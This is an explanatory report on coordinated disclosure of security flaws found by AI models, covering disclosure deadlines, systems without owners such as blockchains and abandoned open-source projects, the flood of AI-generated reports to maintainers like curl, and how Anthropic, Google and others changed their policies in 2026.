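# Coordinated disclosure of AI-found security flaws in systems that nobody owns or that are hard to upgrade

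## What is coordinated disclosure, and what changes when nobody owns the system?

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it, then publishing the details on an agreed date or after a deadline. The aim is to get a fix to users before attackers learn about the flaw. Companies, independent researchers and government agencies have worked this way for more than twenty years, and it works reasonably well for a product with a maker, a support desk and automatic updates.

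Much important software does not fit that model. Volunteers maintain many of the open-source components inside commercial products. No company runs Bitcoin. Some blockchain programs hold other people's money and run on code that nobody can change, and many industrial and household devices remain in use after support for them has ended. AI makes the mismatch more pressing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a progress report by the AI company Anthropic on a programme that gave a strong bug-finding model to selected defenders. Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks, and that progress was now limited by how quickly people could check, report and repair them.

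### Flaws, exploits, patches and scores

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that lets an attacker do something the system should have prevented, such as reading someone else's data or taking over a machine. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. CNCF, a foundation that hosts widely used open-source infrastructure software, gives the example of a program that needs full administrator rights to run. Such a program can do what an administrator can, but that is not a security flaw. An exploit is a working way to use the weakness, usually code or a specially built input. Researchers often write a proof of concept, a demonstration exploit that shows the maker the flaw is real. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, and it normally reaches users as an update.

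Public flaws usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2018-17144 for a flaw in Bitcoin's main software that could have let an attacker inflate the supply of coins. Organisations known as numbering authorities, some of them software makers, assign the numbers and publish a short record for each. The number lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw, as the glossary in the CVE Program's *Terminology* explains, but it does not indicate how severe the flaw is.

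The severity of a flaw is usually scored from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) includes these scores in its public records, but its *Vulnerability Metrics* page cautions that they measure severity, not risk. A critical flaw in a program that few people use may matter less than a medium one in a program that everyone uses. When a maker announces a flaw but declines to give any details, NVD's analysts assume the worst and score it 10.

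NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, is struggling to keep up with new CVEs. Submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST (2026) gave up its goal of adding scores and product lists to every CVE.

### From finding to installed fix

Getting from the discovery of a flaw to a safe system takes six steps. The list below simplifies the phases in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between people who find flaws and the makers of the affected systems since 1988.

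1. A finder discovers the flaw, by reading code, by running automated tests or by setting an AI model to do either.
2. Someone triages it: they check whether the flaw is real, new and serious before anyone works on a fix. A careful finder does this before reporting, and the recipient then does it again.
3. The finder reports it to the vendor (the company that makes the product) or to the project's maintainers. If nobody answers, or if a dozen vendors share the flaw, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
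4. The vendor or maintainer writes a fix and tests it, often with the finder's help.
5. The vendor releases the fix together with an advisory, a public notice of which versions have the flaw and what to do about it.
6. Whoever runs the software installs the fix. This may be a hospital's IT department, a cloud company or somebody with a phone.

Until the sixth step, a machine's copy of the software is as vulnerable as it was on the day the flaw was discovered. Willis (2025), writing for Google's bug-finding team Project Zero, made this point about chips and drivers, where a patch that one company sends to another does not protect phone users until it is installed on their phones. Willis called the delay between the two companies the "upstream patch gap". It adds to the more familiar delay between the public release of an update and when users install it.

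The fifth step can make things worse for a while, because as soon as a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was. Some developers are therefore tempted to release a covert fix, which doesn't disclose that it closes a security flaw or how serious the flaw is. But users then see no reason to install it quickly, and in CERT/CC's experience such fixes reach far fewer machines.

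### Two extremes and a deadline

People have long argued about what the finder of a flaw owes the public. Advocates of full disclosure want everything published at once, including the exploit, so that users can defend themselves or stop using the product, other researchers can confirm the finding, and the maker has to act. Advocates of secrecy tell nobody, or only paying customers, in the hope that attackers will never find the flaw. Makers who prefer secrecy also have less noble reasons, and CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists bad press and trade secrets among them. How well secrecy works is hard to establish because its successes and most of its failures go unseen.

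In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker about a flaw before publishing it, a middle course between secrecy and immediate publication. CERT/CC bases its preference for this approach on earlier research, including a 2006 study by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, which found that neither extreme was best for society as a whole. But a maker with unlimited time could keep the flaw secret indefinitely, so coordinated disclosure came to include a date for publication.

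CERT/CC set one of the early disclosure deadlines. It announced on a security mailing list that, from 9 October 2000, it would publish every flaw reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* page still lists the 45-day limit and the reasons for it. A shorter limit would gain little because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. Without any deadline, researchers tend to conclude that they must publish on their own to make the maker act. CERT/CC shortens the period when attackers are already using a flaw and lengthens it when the repair means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system.

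Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, gave those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), by February 2015 it had published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed the deadline, and the dispute that followed led it to add a 14-day grace period for companies that had already scheduled a patch. For the policy's first five years, its main goal was faster patches (Willis, 2020).

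Google Project Zero later added time for installation to its rule, by trial and error. In 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days even when a fix arrived early. A vendor who patched on day 20 would give users 70 days to update before the details came out, and the team hoped this would encourage faster patching. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast patches came, while vendors kept objecting that details appeared before most users had updated. Since 2021 vendors have had 90 days to make a patch, and users have had 30 more to install it. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 means publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 means publication on day 113. If there is no patch, the details come out on day 90. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to patch it instead of 90.

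Willis expected in 2021 to cut the periods soon, perhaps to 84 and 28 days the next year, but that has not happened. Google has also rarely extended the 90-day deadline. It did so in 10 of 2,103 cases, according to Google Project Zero (2019), which the team has since updated. One of them was Spectre and Meltdown, a family of flaws in the design of processors, which took 216 days. Since July 2025, however, the team has announced within about a week that it has reported a flaw, so that companies further down the chain know to watch for a fix. The notice includes the product, whoever is responsible for it, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out, but no technical details.

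The usual disclosure deadline is now roughly 90 days. Anthropic calls this the industry's longstanding convention, with publication about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. AI companies' own policies vary around 90 days.

### What the practice takes for granted

A disclosure deadline works by threatening a vendor with embarrassment and lost customers unless it ships a fix in time. If a system has no vendor that has customers to lose and can fix the flaw by the deadline, the threat pressures nobody, and publishing the flaw on day 90 still exposes the users.

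Official guidance assumes that a system has a maker. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The guide is for "suppliers", and it adopts a definition of the supplier as the party "typically responsible for and capable of" investigating reports and developing fixes. A footnote notes that expectations differ for open-source maintainers.

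That definition assumes that the system has an owner who will answer and who can change the code. Neither assumption is safe, even for commercial software. CERT/CC's staff describe inexperienced vendors who react to their first report with something like the stages of grief, starting with denial and anger. The definition also assumes that users will update once they can, which is why a patch and a month's wait count as a reasonable ending.

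The last assumption is that the finder is probably the only one who knows about the flaw. During an embargo, the period in which everyone who knows of a flaw agrees to keep it secret, users are safe only if no attacker finds it too. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* gives older estimates of independent rediscovery, in which a second party finds a flaw without having heard of it, and these vary widely. Of 668 flaws in the Chrome browser, 15 had more than one independent finder. Ablon and Bogart studied a private stockpile of unpublished flaws and estimated that outsiders had found and disclosed 5.7 percent of them after a year. Herr and Schneier's figure for Android in 2015 and 2016 was 22 percent a year. If rediscoveries arrive at an even rate, the last two figures imply a chance of about 1 in 70 and 1 in 17, respectively, that someone else finds the flaw within 90 days. Waiting seemed low-risk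 at these rates, but all the estimates predate AI models that many people can use to search the same code.

Coordinated disclosure still went wrong sometimes. In 2014 Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, at about the same time. When the second report came in, the OpenSSL team suspected a leak and went public quickly. CERT/CC thinks better coordination might have meant more fixes were ready when the flaw became public.

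### Four kinds of system that break the assumptions

#### Open-source projects without a responsible company

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and build into other software. A maintainer, often a volunteer, looks after the project and decides which changes to accept. Some projects have support from foundations or employers, but many others depend on one or two people working in their spare time. CNCF's rule for its own projects is that whoever owns the code is responsible for fixing it, which is sensible when the code has an owner. Otherwise, a finder may write to an address that nobody reads, or reach a maintainer who has no contract with anyone and is free to refuse.

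Once a fix exists, distributors that package the software must pass it on, as must every manufacturer with a copy of the code in its product. Nobody has a list of all of them, so nobody can privately warn every user. *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, still recommends coordinated disclosure for most open-source projects. That seems right for the larger ones, since they have someone to coordinate with.

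#### Blockchains governed by consensus rules

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central bookkeeper. New transactions are grouped into blocks, and each block refers to the one before it, forming a single history. A node is a computer that runs the blockchain's software and checks every new block against the consensus rules, which determine which transactions and blocks are valid. For example, Bitcoin's rules forbid spending the same coin twice and limit how many new coins a block may create. No administrator can push an update to the nodes, so each node operator decides whether and when to upgrade.

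The consensus rules can change through a soft fork or a hard fork. A soft fork tightens the rules. Old software still accepts blocks made under the new rules, so the network stays together if the producers of most blocks have upgraded. A hard fork allows something the old rules forbade. Old software rejects the new blocks, so everyone has to upgrade at about the same time. Otherwise there is a chain split, in which parts of the network follow different histories and a payment can exist in one history but not the other. Bitcoin split by accident in 2013, when a database limit that nobody had thought of as a rule made older software reject a block that newer software accepted.

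A security fix that makes blockchain nodes reject something they wrongly accepted is in effect a soft fork, and an attacker who exploits the flaw while only some of the network has upgraded may split the chain. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosures in Cryptocurrencies* (Böhme, Eckey and colleagues, 2020) traces the difficulty of fixing such flaws to the design of cryptocurrencies, which gives no single party the authority to push code updates. It adds that a thief can turn these flaws into money easily and anonymously. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* asks whom to coordinate with when there is no single vendor, but leaves the question open.

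Even when nobody owns a system, a finder can usually report a flaw to the developers of the program that most nodes run. In *Responsible disclosure in the era of cryptocurrencies*, Cory Fields recounts anonymously reporting a critical flaw in Bitcoin Cash, a separate currency derived from Bitcoin, on 25 April 2018. Developers fixed it without incident, and the public learned of it on 7 May. But developers cannot install a fix for anyone else. Under the policy in Bitcoin Core's *Security Advisories*, the developers of Bitcoin's main node software therefore withhold details of medium and high-severity flaws until about a year after the fix first ships. Project Zero waits 30 days. For critical flaws, which threaten the whole network through theft, counterfeit coins or a permanent split, Bitcoin Core's developers have no standard procedure and expect to improvise.

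#### Immutable contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, most often Ethereum. The computers that maintain the blockchain run the program and must all reach the same result, so it can hold money and pay it out by its own rules without a bank. Some authors build in a way to replace the code later. An immutable contract has no such mechanism, so nobody, including its author, can change it after deployment. Users like this because the author cannot rewrite the terms once they have paid in, but it also means that nobody can patch a flaw.

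The developer of a flawed smart contract can publish a corrected copy, but the money stays in the old one until each user moves it. A public warning reaches thieves as quickly as it reaches users, and the thieves are probably paying closer attention. The alternative is a white-hat rescue, in which someone moves the funds out of the flawed contract without the users' prior consent, intending to return them. The technical steps can look much like those of a theft.

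#### Old devices and shared standards

A system that is hard to upgrade may have an owner who is of little help. Fixing a flaw in a connected camera or a factory controller may require new firmware (the software built into the device) or a new device, and CERT/CC expects neither to happen quickly, if at all. The maker may have ended support or gone out of business. A finder can still turn to a government coordinator, since CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* covers industrial control systems and medical devices, but the coordinator cannot write the firmware if the maker no longer exists. Switching to another product can also be harder than it is with software. CERT/CC caused a stir in 2004 by advising people to use a different web browser, and its staff now ask readers to imagine the same advice about a car.

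A shared standard is a published specification that lets products from many makers work together. If the specification has a flaw, every product that follows it has the flaw too, and a single maker who departs from it may make its product incompatible with the others. CERT/CC met an extreme case with a weakness common to all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The method's inventors had deployed no systems, and it was impossible to list everyone who had.

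| System | Whom a finder can tell | Who can fix the flaw | Who must act for the fix to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source project without a responsible company | The maintainers, if they answer, and large distributors | The maintainers, or anyone whose patch they accept | Distributors and product makers, then users |
| Blockchain governed by consensus rules | Developers of the main node software | Those developers, who can only offer a new version | Enough node operators and block producers |
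| Immutable contract | The author, if anyone knows who that is | Nobody | Each user, by moving funds, or a white-hat rescuer |
| Old device or shared standard | The maker, if it still exists; a standards body; a government coordinator | The maker, if it still supports the device; the body that keeps the standard | Owners, by updating or replacing devices; every maker that follows the standard |

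## How fast does AI find flaws, and how fast can maintainers fix them?

The fullest public record of what happens when AI finds flaws in bulk covers open-source projects, and much of it comes from Anthropic. In the months before May 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview, the restricted model behind Project Glasswing, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. On 22 May, it published the number of flaws at each step from suspected flaw to patch.

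### Anthropic's scan, step by step

The model produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic's staff did the rest. They tried to reproduce each flaw and reassessed its severity. They found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) were high or critical, so about three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them.

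Anthropic then applied the 62.4 percent rate to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that nearly 3,900 are serious. This estimate holds only if the 4,450 unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones. If the firms started with the most alarming candidates, the true number is lower.

Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers but had not yet managed to report another 827 confirmed ones. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14 percent.

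The 530 is slightly too high as a denominator. Some maintainers ask for findings before the outside check, and Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these unvetted reports. The 530 includes 175 of them because the model had rated them high or critical. If those 175 held up at the same 62.4 percent rate, about 109 would be serious, and the patch rate would rise only from 14 to 16 percent.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low rate. First, most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet run out, so more patches were on the way. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic only learns of those fixes by scanning for them. Third, maintainers had too much to do. A serious flaw from the scan took two weeks to patch on average, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed time to design the patches.

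Organisations that own their code moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using one of Anthropic's publicly available models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

### The same count in November

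Anthropic keeps a running total of the flaws it has reported and the patches made on a public dashboard. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97. The latest count, dated 2 November, is 5,087 reports to 680 projects and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

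Over those 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 percent to 12 percent. (The 14 percent in May covered only serious flaws.) But the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day, while the number of patches grew by about three a day.

The deadlines no longer explain much of this, because all 1,596 reports from May were more than 90 days old by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, about 60 percent of the reports would still have been unpatched in November. Any silent fixes that Anthropic missed, and any duplicates it has since removed from the list, would lower that share, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

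Triage is also behind. As of November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. They judged 94.2 percent of these real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "real" to include duplicates and bugs that the maintainer will never fix. The firms had vetted only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly and warns that they may include false positives. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, leaving roughly 1,450 unanswered.

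Some of the reports were also duplicates. Three of the November totals were lower than October's because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reports described the same bugs as each other. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed that a few flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. One of these was in OpenSSL, where the security company AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

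### From invented flaws to real ones

Maintainers were complaining about AI reports long before this, but for a different reason. The change is easiest to follow at curl, a data-transfer tool and code library with billions of installations, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about it often.

According to conference slides from GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, about 20 percent of the reports to curl in mid-2025 were AI "slop" and only about 5 percent were legitimate. Slop reads like a security report but describes nothing real. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, describes a report that blamed a function that did not exist, claimed a crash that did not happen, and offered a made-up debugging session as proof. A volunteer still had to read it to find that out. In another talk, Stenberg listed the effects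 on the team, including lost sleep, worse mental health and a growing risk of dismissing a real report.

curl had been paying for reports through a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for security flaws. It ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports. Stenberg hoped that slop would dry up without the money and that the best researchers would write in anyway. Reports by email and through GitHub worked less well than the team had expected, so after about a month it went back to HackerOne, still without paying, as Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) recounts.

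AI was useful to the project even during the worst of the slop. In a talk reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg complained about slop but also described AI tools finding flaws that other tools had missed.

Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, summed up the reports curl received after returning to HackerOne in March as "Higher volume, higher quality". According to the news site daily.dev's summary of that post, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the volume had doubled again, and 15 to 16 percent of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities. In October Stenberg wrote that slop had been practically gone since the spring.

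Curl's 2026 reports were "mostly valid" only if ordinary bugs count along with security flaws. About one in six described a real vulnerability, and a further 43 percent or so described a real bug that was not a security flaw, for a total of nearly 60 percent. The models are good at finding mistakes in code but much weaker at judging whether an attacker could exploit them.

That kind of report takes longer to handle than slop did. The fix is usually quick, but someone who knows the code first has to work out whether the bug is real, whether it matters for security and which versions have it. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per report, and longer for the better ones.

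### What the flood did to projects

In May 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He added that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. In his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026), Stenberg wrote that about ten new reports arrived every day during one stretch in October and that sorting them took most of the week.

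The OpenSSL team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that the security reports and enquiries it receives had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds said the private mailing list for security reports about the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had become "almost entirely unmanageable". He said this was because different researchers were running the same AI tools over the same code and reporting the same flaws. Each person who sends a duplicate report expects an answer.

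Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of OpenSSF, says in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that popular projects used to get two or three bug reports a week and less popular ones got one a month. By March, some were getting hundreds at once. Many of the senders could not answer maintainers' follow-up questions, which suggests that they had not found the flaws themselves or did not understand them.

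The rise in security reports went well beyond a few famous projects. Maintainers on GitHub can open a private channel for these reports, and GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) counts about 550 private reports a week in January and more than 3,000 a week for most of May. The rise also delayed the work of GitHub's staff, who check advisories before automated tools use them to warn developers about flawed components. In May they published 1,560 advisories, over five times the usual number, but a meaningful share still took several weeks. A user can therefore wait for a warning about a flaw that the maintainer has already fixed. At the end of November, *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) still described researchers using the private channel "at record scale".

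People who object to AI often suggest that Stenberg just ignore the reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers that curl gives its users no guarantees and has no legal duty to fix anything, but a real flaw endangers users however it was found, and an attacker with the same tools won't ignore it. Some of curl's developers also sell support contracts that include secure releases.

### A worked example of the queue

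A hypothetical example shows how quickly a team with such a load can start missing 90-day deadlines. Suppose a project receives 70 reports a month, a figure taken from OpenSSL, and can handle 20, a made-up number that is not an estimate of OpenSSL's capacity. Its backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 150 after three months. If the team takes reports in order of arrival, a new one then waits 150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 months before anyone opens it, four and a half months after its 90-day deadline.

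Once 60 reports are in the queue, a new one will wait longer than 90 days. At 50 a month, the queue reaches 60 in 36 days.

Working faster delays the problem but doesn't solve it. If 70 reports arrive each month and the team doubles its pace to 40, the backlog still grows by 30 a month and the wait passes 90 days after four months. If the team stays at 20 a month and a filter removes the 30 percent of reports that are duplicates, 49 still arrive each month and the wait passes 90 days after about two months. The queue stays stable only if far fewer reports arrive or the team grows substantially.

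The order in which the team reads reports probably matters more. curl's developers say they could quickly tell that over 90 percent of the reports they received in the last few years were below high severity. If that were true of the invented project, about seven of its 70 monthly reports would be serious, and the team could easily handle those by taking them first. Somebody would still have to glance at all 70 to find the seven, because the ratings in the reports aren't reliable enough. Mythos Preview often rated flaws too high. The other 63 may never be dealt with, which is a problem if an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

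### Checking before reporting

The cost of finding a flaw has fallen much further than the cost of checking one. One of Stenberg's October slides cites the security company Contrast Security's figures for an AI scan of a large business application, which cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, which the company priced at $128,000, not including any fixes. A business pays for this review when the application is its own, but when somebody scans an open-source project and sends in the output, the maintainers have to review it in their free time.

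Several programmes in 2026 moved that work back to the finder. In June OpenAI and Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, announced Patch the Planet, in which engineers use OpenAI's models to search a project, check the results by hand and then help the maintainers fix the flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that the manual check matters because the models find real flaws but also produce many false positives. The engineers reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's own documents on what counts as a security problem, remove duplicates and reconsider the severity. Maintainers decide which patches go in and how disclosure happens.

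Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for the first week to work on 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go programming language. *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that they found hundreds of bugs, opened 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and filed 51 public issues. When the company wrote the report, maintainers had accepted 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. These counts exclude anything sent through private channels.

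The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, were the fastest, writing and merging fixes for all eight flaws in one private batch within hours. At python.org, the engineers added automatic security checks to the site's software build process, and Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been bug fixes.

The company also learned that week what a maintainer can do alone. Removing duplicates is fairly easy, because even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones. Filtering out false positives and correcting the severity is harder, since models without guidance rate everything critical. The most helpful measure was a file, read by AI tools before they start, that describes what the project does and doesn't treat as a vulnerability. Such a file greatly reduced false positives for PyCA, a Python project that maintains cryptography software.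 A maintainer spends some time writing it once, and every later finder who reads it sends fewer bad reports.

By late October Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, and maintainers had merged fixes for 466, or 23 percent. Another 213 had a fix waiting for a maintainer to accept it. So the programme ran into the same delay as Anthropic, even though professional engineers checked the findings and wrote patches.

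GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 explains the procedure in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). A Microsoft model did the first scan, GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that each remaining flaw was real and proposed a fix. The manual check took about two days per project on average. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in a released version.

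One maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, used to spend 30 minutes to an hour reading and understanding a security report before starting on the repair, and found that reports with a checked suggestion made the work much more efficient. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, agreed that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, but said that fixing them still depends entirely on the limited time maintainers have.

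Microsoft's researchers had also used the same system, codenamed MDASH, on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 merged fixes.

| Programme and date of count | Flaws reported | Flaws with a fix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high and critical only, 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, all severities, 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, all severities, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
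| Patch the Planet, late October | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Microsoft on Linux, 11 November | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, 15 November | 99 | 55 | 56% |

In these figures, projects did not fix more when they received fewer reports. Anthropic averaged about seven reports per project, the GitHub and Microsoft pilot about 17 and Patch the Planet 29. A better explanation for the difference in fixes is that the pilot and Patch the Planet checked their findings first and offered help with the repair, whereas nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's reports went out without an outside check. Selection must also account for some of the difference. Projects apply to join Patch the Planet, and the six in the pilot came from a list that GitHub already funds, so all of them had somebody to respond to reports. Nobody has yet separated the two effects by sending checked and unchecked reports to similar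 projects.

### Sending the fix with the report

A report that includes a patch should save the maintainer some work, and AI models can write patches. The curl project has published an unusually complete test of whether such patches are good enough. In October it joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects at their maintainers' request. On 5 November curl's developers received a single automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with suggested patches. The scanner had rated one of them medium and 44 low (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

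The curl team reviewed all 45 findings and confirmed five, or 11 percent, as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining finding reported correct code as flawed, and Stenberg explains that its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it described. He judged the reports to be of high quality but said they classified far too many findings as vulnerabilities. Someone who understands the code still needs to review suggested patches before they are accepted.

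Even so, people who want help with a flaw increasingly have to supply a patch. Akrites, a programme that the Linux Foundation announced at the end of June, aims to be a shared response team for open-source projects. It collects reports from AI companies, security firms and large users of open source, removes the duplicates, checks the rest and passes fixes to the maintainers. Robinson, who is also its chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that Akrites requires a patch with every request for help. Akrites received thousands of reports within two months, and Robinson estimated that 30 percent were duplicates.

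### Money and staff

The help comes as money, people or software. Anthropic pays for outside triage and has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, to help maintainers process reports. OpenAI brought in HackerOne and the security firm Calif to do triage for Patch the Planet, and gives participating projects accounts and credits for its models. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund supported all six projects in the pilot, whose software is downloaded more than 20 billion times a month. Each member of Akrites pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers.

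IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed the largest sum, $5 billion, along with 20,000 engineers, to Project Lightwell, which repairs open-source components for Red Hat's business customers. Banks are among its first users. The software company Chainguard runs a similar programme, Athena, which gives its members patched versions before the flaw becomes public. Chainguard says it also coordinates disclosure with the original projects. Both programmes may produce many fixes. But a company can pay for a repaired copy of a component without paying the volunteer who maintains the original, and until the original project accepts the fix, everyone else who uses the component remains exposed.

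It is too early to know whether Akrites or the others work. Robinson has said the system should handle tens of thousands of reports and produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, told Infosecurity Magazine that launching and publicising such a project is far easier than handling disclosure at that scale, and he wants to see published disclosures as proof. Even at the low end of Robinson's range, maintainers would together have to review dozens of patches a day, and most of the programmes leave that review to maintainers who were already short of time.

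Some projects have nobody to review patches. Robinson estimated that 16 to 40 percent of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use, and is looking for people to take them over. Grants and patches cannot help such a project until somebody takes it over, because nobody with the right to change the code is there to receive them.

### Working in the open

curl chose a cheaper remedy, which was to give up secrecy for most reports. Since 26 October the project has asked finders to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, blames the change entirely on the "avalanche" and says that all the key maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage. Private reports reach only the few people on the security team. Anyone can check a public report,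 spot that it is a duplicate, write the patch or help with the advisory.

By mid-November, curl had received more than 50 reports under the new rule and had 18 vulnerabilities awaiting publication with its next release, according to *Daniel's week* (14 November 2026). The following week it received eight new reports, none of them a real vulnerability. One quiet week is weak evidence of a lasting decline, and Stenberg had predicted in October that the load would keep rising as the tools improve.

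The effect on the workforce may last longer. In *Daniel's week* (21 November 2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had merged code from a record number of people that year, more than 200, and that the public reports gave newcomers more places to start. Five of them had already made ten or more accepted changes. Many had help from AI tools, and Stenberg was spending more time reviewing their submissions.

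## What rules do AI companies and governments set for these findings?

curl's maintainers can choose how they receive reports, but they cannot choose when a finder publishes. The finder's own policy sets that date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a written policy for flaws that their staff and models find in other people's software, and in November 2026 Anthropic and Google both announced much shorter deadlines. Governments have rules too, though these mostly bind companies that sell products.

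### Google's fixed date

Google's Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule with a policy called "Full X" on 13 November 2026 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The team now publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

Users lose the 30 days they had to install a patch. If the patch comes out on day 47, they have 43 days to install it under Full 90 and 13 days under Full 60. If it comes out on day 83, they have a week under Full 90, while under Full 60 the details of the flaw come out 23 days before the patch.

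Silvanovich gives two main reasons. Attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details for a month after the patch only creates a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves no time to argue with each vendor about whether a fix counts, while software can apply a fixed date automatically. Exceptions remain for flaws that attackers are already using (Google's seven-day rule applies to those), flaws that others have made public, and vendors that ask for publication. The team may also make a rare exception for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

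The vendors that receive most of Project Zero's reports had three worries about a sudden cut to its deadline: attackers would learn of unfixed flaws while vendors were still working to patch faster, vendors would fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones from elsewhere, and vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Phasing in the cut over more than a year helps with the first and third. The second remains because a short deadline moves a flaw up the queue however dangerous it is, and a team that can handle only a fraction of the reports it receives needs to choose the most serious ones.

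### Anthropic's two deadlines

Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which cut its 90-day limit to 30 days for high and critical flaws and to 45 days for all others. The new limits apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for months, because another model is increasingly likely to find it too.

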